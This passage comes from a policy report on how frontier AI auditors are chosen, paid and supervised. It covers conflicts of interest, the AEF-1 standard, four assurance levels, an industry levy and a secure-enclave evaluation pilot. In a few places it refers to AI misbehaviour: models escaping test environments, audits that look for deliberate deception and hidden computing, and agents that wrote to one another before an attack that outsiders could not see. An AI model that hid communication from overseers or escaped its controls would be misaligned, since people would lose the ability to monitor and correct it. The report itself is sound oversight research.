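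The threat of losing a licence did little to restrain Gujarat's auditors, and it would restrain verifiers only if somebody checked their work. Waiting for a certified model to cause serious harm would be a slow way to find a bad verifier, since even a dangerous model may not cause a disaster for years.

Insurance might provide a better reward. Freedman and Hadfield expect that trusted verification would let insurers cover the risks of advanced AI. An insurer that charged less for a certified model would lose money if the certificate was worthless, so it would have reason to learn which verifiers are strict. This works less well for catastrophes, which are too rare to show much about a verifier and might cost more than any insurer could pay.

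### A security consultant becomes the auditor

A developer might pay a security firm $4 million a year to help keep its unreleased models from being stolen or escaping their test environments. In December 2026, it might hire the same firm for another $1 million to audit its safety controls under the accord. The firm would be judging some of its own work, and a harsh report could put its security contract at risk, which provides four-fifths of its income from the developer.

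| Rule or proposal | Legal status | Effect on the firm |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Can take the audit without disclosing the consulting |
| SB 53 | In force | Can take the audit; the developer must summarise outside evaluators' involvement, but not their other contracts |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 |
| FRONTIER Act | Not passed | Would depend on the conditions of the licence |
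| SB 813 (2025 version) | Stalled in 2025 | No specific ban, but the attorney general would consider the firm's independence before approving it |
| Letter from the AI Evaluator Forum | No legal force | Could not work as an embedded assessor if the consulting is significant |

The accord requires the auditor to be "independent", and a critic could fairly argue that this firm isn't. The developer could answer that the firm is a separate company with its own owners and professional standards. Since the accord neither defines the word nor appoints anyone to interpret it, the developer's view would prevail unless its board objected.

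The developer might violate SB 53 indirectly. If its published framework promised independent assessments and it described this audit as one, California's attorney general could argue that the statement was misleading. The developer could avoid this problem by calling the firm a "third party", which would be accurate.

Under Desai's proposal, the firm could hold both contracts but would have to disclose the consulting before starting the audit. The board could then choose a different auditor, or at least have another firm examine the security controls. Disclosure to the board alone would not help customers, who would need to see it in a published report.

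The accord doesn't require the firm to end its consulting contract before the audit, even though both concern the same controls. The EU's rules for platform audits would forbid this arrangement if they applied here, because they require a 12-month gap between such consulting and the audit.

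## Proposals for choosing, paying and supervising assessors differently

The White House accord doesn't define what makes an auditor independent, but a group of assessors, the AI Evaluator Forum, had already set out conditions for themselves in their first standard, AEF-1, in 2025. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, draws on AEF-1 and proposes a much larger system for choosing and supervising auditors. Neither AEF-1 nor the paper settles who should pay them.

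### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation, which assessors can write into their contracts with developers. Its 26 authors include staff of METR, Transluce, Epoch AI and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. Assessors were therefore partly writing rules for themselves. SecureBio, a Forum member that tests AI models for biological risks, has adopted the standard and explains how it meets five conditions:

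- Access. The assessor needs enough access and resources to do the work. SecureBio asks for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, and tells readers if its access was too limited to judge a risk.
- Conflicts of interest. Payment cannot depend on the results, and the assessor must disclose possible conflicts, including financial dependence. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and states in every public report whether it took money.
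- Autonomy. The assessor chooses the methods, including what counts as success or failure. SecureBio also controls the analysis and wording of its own reports.
- Transparency. A report should identify the assessor and explain the scope of the work and any limits on access or publication.
- Sensitive information. SecureBio lets a developer point out confidential business information before publication, but not remove unfavourable results. It says whether any removal affects its conclusions.

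SecureBio also follows practices that would have avoided much of the trouble over FrontierMath. It tests models on a held-out set of problems that nobody outside SecureBio sees. When it runs other problems on a developer's behalf, it withholds the solutions and reports only overall scores, so the developer can't tell which problems to train its models on.

AEF-1 binds only the assessors who adopt it, and it does not stop developers from choosing their own assessors. A developer that dislikes its conditions can therefore look for an assessor with looser ones. Bak-Coleman's complaint that the standard overlooks recent employees and pending job offers still applies. AVERI's director, Miles Brundage, calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" in *The Launch of AVERI* and wants a more demanding standard for full audits. Brundage and colleagues also want independent watchdogs to check whether published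 assessments meet AEF-1. Without such checks, readers have to rely on each assessor's description of its own conduct.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues argue that readers need to know how thoroughly an auditor investigated. They propose four levels of assurance, each requiring more time and access than the one below it and ruling out more kinds of error. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

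| Level | What the auditor does | Rules on independence | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Tests one system for a few weeks or months, relying heavily on the company's statements | Disclosure of conflicts | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Checks systems and company practices directly over several months | Cooling-off periods, income from several clients, disclosed contract terms | $1 million or more |
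| 3, high | Has continuous access for years and may examine anything | Stricter financial disclosure, and payment from someone other than the developer | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Checks continuously for deliberate deception, including hidden computing | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

A level 1 auditor might report that three weeks of tests turned up no sign that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That auditor would not notice if the company had a second, more dangerous model. A level 3 auditor could use the company's computing records to confirm that it had not hidden a large training run. Level 4 is for readers who expect cheating, such as the United States and China when they check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI.

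In January 2026 only level 1 was in use. Brundage and colleagues gave METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report as an example. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for all developers of advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

The weakest part of this scheme is that it lets developers keep paying their auditors up to level 3, when nobody can yet carry out a level 3 audit. Auditors at the lower levels have the least hard evidence and so the most room to be lenient. Gujarat's auditors had a far simpler job than a level 1 auditor would have, yet they reported falsely when the factories they audited chose and paid them. The case for independent payment is therefore at least as strong at the lower levels as at the higher ones.

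### Who may lead an audit

Under the paper's rules, the person leading an audit may not directly own shares in the developer. Others working on the audit may own shares if they disclose them. The rules are looser for them because many experts in advanced AI hold shares in the companies that build it. Several of these companies are private, so a former employee may be unable to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues feared that a complete ban would leave too few qualified people. In January they estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on such assessments.

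The paper loosens the rules on cooling-off periods for the same reason. Someone who has just left a developer could not lead an audit of it, but could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question. A firm could abuse this by appointing a lead auditor who signs the report while the former employee does the real work. The paper suggests making lead auditors sign their findings personally, which has improved results in financial auditing. It also asks auditors to justify any departure from the usual rules and disclose it prominently. Giving each exception an expiry date would help, since the shortage of experts should ease as more people train.

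An audit firm should also avoid relying on any one client for a material share of its income. Other industries often cap that share at 10% or 15% of annual fees, which would be hard to meet in AI. A firm that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord, and earned the same from each, would get 16.7% of its income from each one. It would need seven clients paying equal fees to get below 15%, and ten to reach 10%. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest a higher limit, or that firms take on work outside the most advanced part of the industry.

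Standard contracts would replace today's private deals, under which the public sometimes doesn't even learn who the assessor was. If every contract guaranteed the same minimum access and the same right to report, a developer would gain nothing by looking for an assessor willing to accept worse terms, though it could still look for one who would judge it more leniently.

The paper also says that auditors should be free to widen an audit when they find something unexpected, and should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. Financial auditors already treat such refusals this way. If this rule had been in place last July, METR and Redwood could have asked OpenAI to justify keeping its safeguards off limits, and counted a poor answer against the company.

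### An auditor of auditors

To check that auditors follow these rules, Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit supervisor modelled on the body that inspects American accounting firms. A government would give final approval to its standards, but the supervisor could pay the higher-than-government salaries needed to recruit people who understand AI. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation for serious violations.

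One suggested way to inspect an audit is to have a second auditor repeat it with the same access. The supervisor could then compare the two auditors' conclusions from the same evidence. This resembles the backchecks in Gujarat, and inspection has the best record among the accounting reforms that followed Enron.

The supervisor could come under pressure too. The paper proposes that several governments appoint and remove the supervisor's board members, which would make it harder for any one government to control. It also proposes funding the supervisor from varied sources and reserving a significant share of board seats for people from outside both AI and auditing. The troubles at CAISI show why it matters to divide control of the board among governments. But governments that disagree about AI might also disagree about whom to appoint, and a deadlocked board could not supervise effectively.

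Accreditation could start sooner, since it doesn't need a law. A basic qualification would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further certificates in subjects such as biosecurity. One aim of the proposal is to train academics, including graduate students, many of whom already have the technical skills. That would considerably enlarge the pool of assessors, but it would also bring in people who may soon apply for jobs at the companies they audit.

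The paper proposes that, until governments act, AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund watchdogs that report at least quarterly on audit quality. A watchdog funded by AI companies would have its own conflict of interest. A cheaper option is a public tracker listing each company's policies, lead auditor and latest audit conclusions. Researchers had to work out from separate reports that X had replaced FTI after a critical audit of its platform, a change that a tracker would let anyone see.

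### Who else could pay

Because there is so little evidence, Brundage and colleagues recommended no particular way of paying auditors, but they wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Brundage has since suggested paying auditors from pooled industry money, or adopting a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". Gujarat's 2015 reform takes the second approach.

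Lawmakers and companies have mostly favored letting developers hire their own auditors. MINT reports that an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large developers to hire independent auditors starting in 2028 and publish summaries of the audits. OpenAI wants the same in federal law. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares three federal proposals and calls OpenAI's the weakest at separating developers from testers, because developers would hire their own auditors. Fathom would prefer that the government license evaluators.

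There are at least five alternatives to payment by the developer.

| Who pays | Who selects the assessor | New conflict of interest | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pool run by a regulator | The regulator, perhaps at random | Politicians may lean on the regulator | A randomised trial, but of pollution audits |
| An industry levy | An independent fund | The fund may try to please its largest contributors | A similar fund for AI safety research, but no test of its effect on audits |
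| Insurers | The insurer | The insurer cares only about losses it covers | A long history with industrial machinery, none with advanced AI |
| Business customers | The customers | Customers who depend on a model may not want bad news | Mixed results from bond ratings |
| Philanthropy | The donor picks whom to fund, but the developer picks whom to admit | Assessors may come to share their donors' priorities | METR and others have published critical reports, but nobody has compared them with paid assessors |

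Having the regulator pay assessors from a central pool is the proposal with the best evidence, but the trial in Gujarat that supports it also assigned auditors at random and checked their work. A government that collected the money but gave every contract to a favoured firm would leave out these more important parts. Random assignment would limit favouritism, but AI has few assessors and they specialise, so one chosen at random may lack the right expertise.

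Insurers need to judge risks accurately, and this has led to the creation of inspection bodies before. Germany's TÜV inspection associations began after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and more than 20 businessmen set up an association to inspect and insure boilers. But an insurer has little reason to pay someone to audit the risk of losses above its policy limit. If an AI failure did $10 billion of damage and the policy paid at most $50 million, the insurer would bear only 0.5% of the loss. Brundage and colleagues therefore think insurance is better suited to everyday failures of AI products than to the much less certain risks of developing new models. Some insurers have started to exclude harm from AI altogether. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly whether to allow this, so that businesses know which risks they are carrying themselves.

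Business customers are less promising as payers. A bank that uses a model would benefit from an audit, but so would every other bank that uses it, and each would prefer that somebody else paid. A bank that has built its systems around the model might also prefer not to learn of a serious flaw. Customers can still create demand for audits without paying for them directly. Brundage and colleagues want governments to insist on audits before buying AI for health care or defence. Such a rule would require an audit, but a second rule would be needed to stop the seller from picking the auditor.

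Philanthropy has paid for much of the work described in this report. It removes the assessor's financial tie to the developer, but the developer still controls access, as METR's experience shows. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field, and propose a levy instead.

### A levy in numbers

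Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading AI company pay about 0.05% of what it spends on buildings and equipment for general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimate this at $10–50 million per company, roughly what large American companies pay to have their accounts audited. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference and would move to a different company after a set period.

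Suppose five developers spend $100 billion, $80 billion, $60 billion, $40 billion and $20 billion a year, or $300 billion in all. A levy of 0.05% would raise $150 million. Suppose also that a year-round audit costs $6 million per developer, that a second team repeats a fifth of the work, and that running the fund costs $4 million. The bill would be

5 × $6 million + 5 × $1.2 million + $4 million = $40 million

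A levy of about 0.013% would cover this. The largest developer would pay $13.3 million and the smallest $2.7 million. Money is therefore not the main obstacle. At $500,000 a year per specialist, including computing, the full $150 million would employ 300 specialists, roughly as many as the whole field had in January 2026.

The fund removes the assessor's reason to please a particular developer, as long as that developer cannot leave. In a voluntary fund, the largest developer could leave after a bad report. The fund would then lose $13.3 million in income but save only $7.2 million on that developer's audit. This gap of about $6 million would give the fund's managers a reason to keep the developer happy. If all five developers paid $8 million each, the gap would be only $0.8 million whichever one left, but equal payments would weigh more heavily on the smallest company. A compulsory levy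 would avoid both problems, because larger developers could be charged more without being able to leave.

The basis of the levy could also cause disputes. A developer that rents its computers might report little spending on equipment, while one that owns them would pay much more for the same amount of AI work. Each company would have an incentive to classify its data centres as something other than AI.

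### Protecting researchers who test without permission

Terms of service and legal threats can deter researchers from testing even released models. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, which reviewed the policies of seven major AI companies, points out that researchers need accounts, which the companies can restrict. Companies also block some requests that researchers would need to make.

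A "safe harbour" would protect outside assessors who act in good faith. Brundage and colleagues want it to cover both lawsuits and account suspensions. Researchers would qualify only if they followed published rules, reported flaws responsibly and did not steal or misuse sensitive information. In a dispute, someone would decide afterwards whether they had met these conditions. Developers can offer this protection without waiting for a law by promising in their own terms not to retaliate, as many companies already do for researchers who report security flaws.

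The protection matters most for tests that would fail if researchers had to ask permission first. To learn whether a developer catches criminals who split an attack across several accounts, a researcher has to look like an ordinary user. If the developer knows which accounts to expect, the test shows only how it treats accounts it knows are testing it. Researchers without any agreement also have no future access to protect, so the developer has much less influence over what they report.

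But a safe harbour gives researchers no access they didn't already have. They still can't examine training data, versions without safeguards or unreleased models, including those a developer uses only internally. A safe harbour would not have helped anyone outside OpenAI discover what its agents were writing to one another before the attack on Hugging Face.

Invited auditors may need legal protection too. An audit firm with fees of $1 million could be sued for far more if its honest report lowered a developer's share price, so it might avoid the riskiest companies, where an audit would be most useful. But overly broad protection could leave neither the auditor nor the developer liable to people harmed by the AI. Brundage and colleagues recognise this and would keep the protection narrow.

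### How independent is AVERI?

AVERI's own independence deserves the scrutiny it wants applied to auditors. Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. According to The Decoder, it had raised $7.5 million, some of it from AI company employees who, in Brundage's words, "know where the bodies are buried". AVERI refuses cash from the leading AI companies and their executives but accepts donations from their other staff and former staff. METR's rules on current employees would forbid some of these donations.

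MINT reports that AVERI also accepts free use of models from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. Like the tokens that METR receives, this access is a subsidy if AVERI uses it for its own research. AVERI could risk displeasing one of these companies because it would still have five other suppliers.

Some of the other donors have a more direct interest in AVERI's advice. One is the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer. Two of its staff co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper with 48 authors. The paper recommends that governments require their AI suppliers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks, and it calls insurers "natural principals" for auditing, meaning that they are well placed to hire auditors. Fathom, another donor, campaigns for licensed verifiers and also had an author on the paper. Staff of METR and Apollo, which would probably get more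 work if audits became universal, also co-wrote it.

None of this shows that the recommendations are wrong. AVERI names its donors and says that none of them provides most of its funding. The paper lists its authors' employers, does not recommend payment by insurers, and warns about the limits of insurance. AVERI is mainly a research institute and wants other organisations to do most of the auditing, so the main risk is biased advice rather than a biased verdict on a particular model. But it endorsed the Illinois law, under which developers will commission their own audits, and because its purpose is to spread auditing, it has a reason to accept a weak requirement rather than none.

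AVERI has carried out at least one evaluation itself. In the summer of 2026 it tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, in a way that kept each side's secrets from the other. AVERI encrypted its test questions and Google encrypted the model. Both went into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner should not be able to read. Each side first approved the code that would run there. The design let secret parts of the code call only functions on an agreed list, none of which could send data out. AVERI alone then decrypted and marked the answers.

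This is a promising remedy for the problem with FrontierMath, because the developer never sees the questions. The protection still had gaps, because the enclave ran on Google's own cloud, Google's services checked which code was running, and AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of that code.

AVERI took no payment for the work, as Brundage said when asked publicly. It gave Google its findings in a confidential report, and the public received an account of the method but no safety score. The pilot therefore addressed access to the questions but gave the public no new information about the model.

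### What strict separation would cost

A two-year cooling-off period would exclude an expert who left a developer last month, and much of that person's knowledge would be out of date by the time it ended. Strict rules can also take time to apply. If a developer plans to release a model in three weeks, and a fund needs two weeks to check for conflicts and draw an assessor's name, only one week is left for testing.

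The rules differ a good deal in how much expertise they exclude. Cooling-off periods and bans on owning shares rule out some experts, which is why Brundage and colleagues relax them for everyone except the lead auditor. Paying assessors through a fund excludes nobody, because the same experts can do the same work whoever pays them. Taking the choice of assessor away from the developer also loses little expertise, provided that whoever chooses knows which specialists the job needs.

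Outsiders can also have expertise that a developer lacks. Apollo Research argued in July 2026, in a proposal that MINT describes, that a specialist in deceptive models can learn from several companies, while each company's staff see only their own. Developers are very good at fixing faults that make a product worse, but have less reason to look for faults that don't.

Much of the delay comes from negotiating every assessment separately. The report on the Google pilot put the extra computing at under 5% and found that the main expense was legal agreements and code review. Standard contracts would shorten the legal work, and a fund could appoint assessors long before a release. Apollo also wants assessors to study a model's training as it happens, which would not delay the release.

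Rotation is harder to defend. Koivula and Tlaie would replace assessors after a set period, but Italy's experience suggests that new auditors do worse work while they learn about a client. Brundage and colleagues also want a lead auditor at level 3 to stay for several years. A fund could keep two teams on each developer and replace one at a time, so that one team always knows the company well. The levy example already includes a second team, which repeats a fifth of the first team's work and could take over when the first team leaves.
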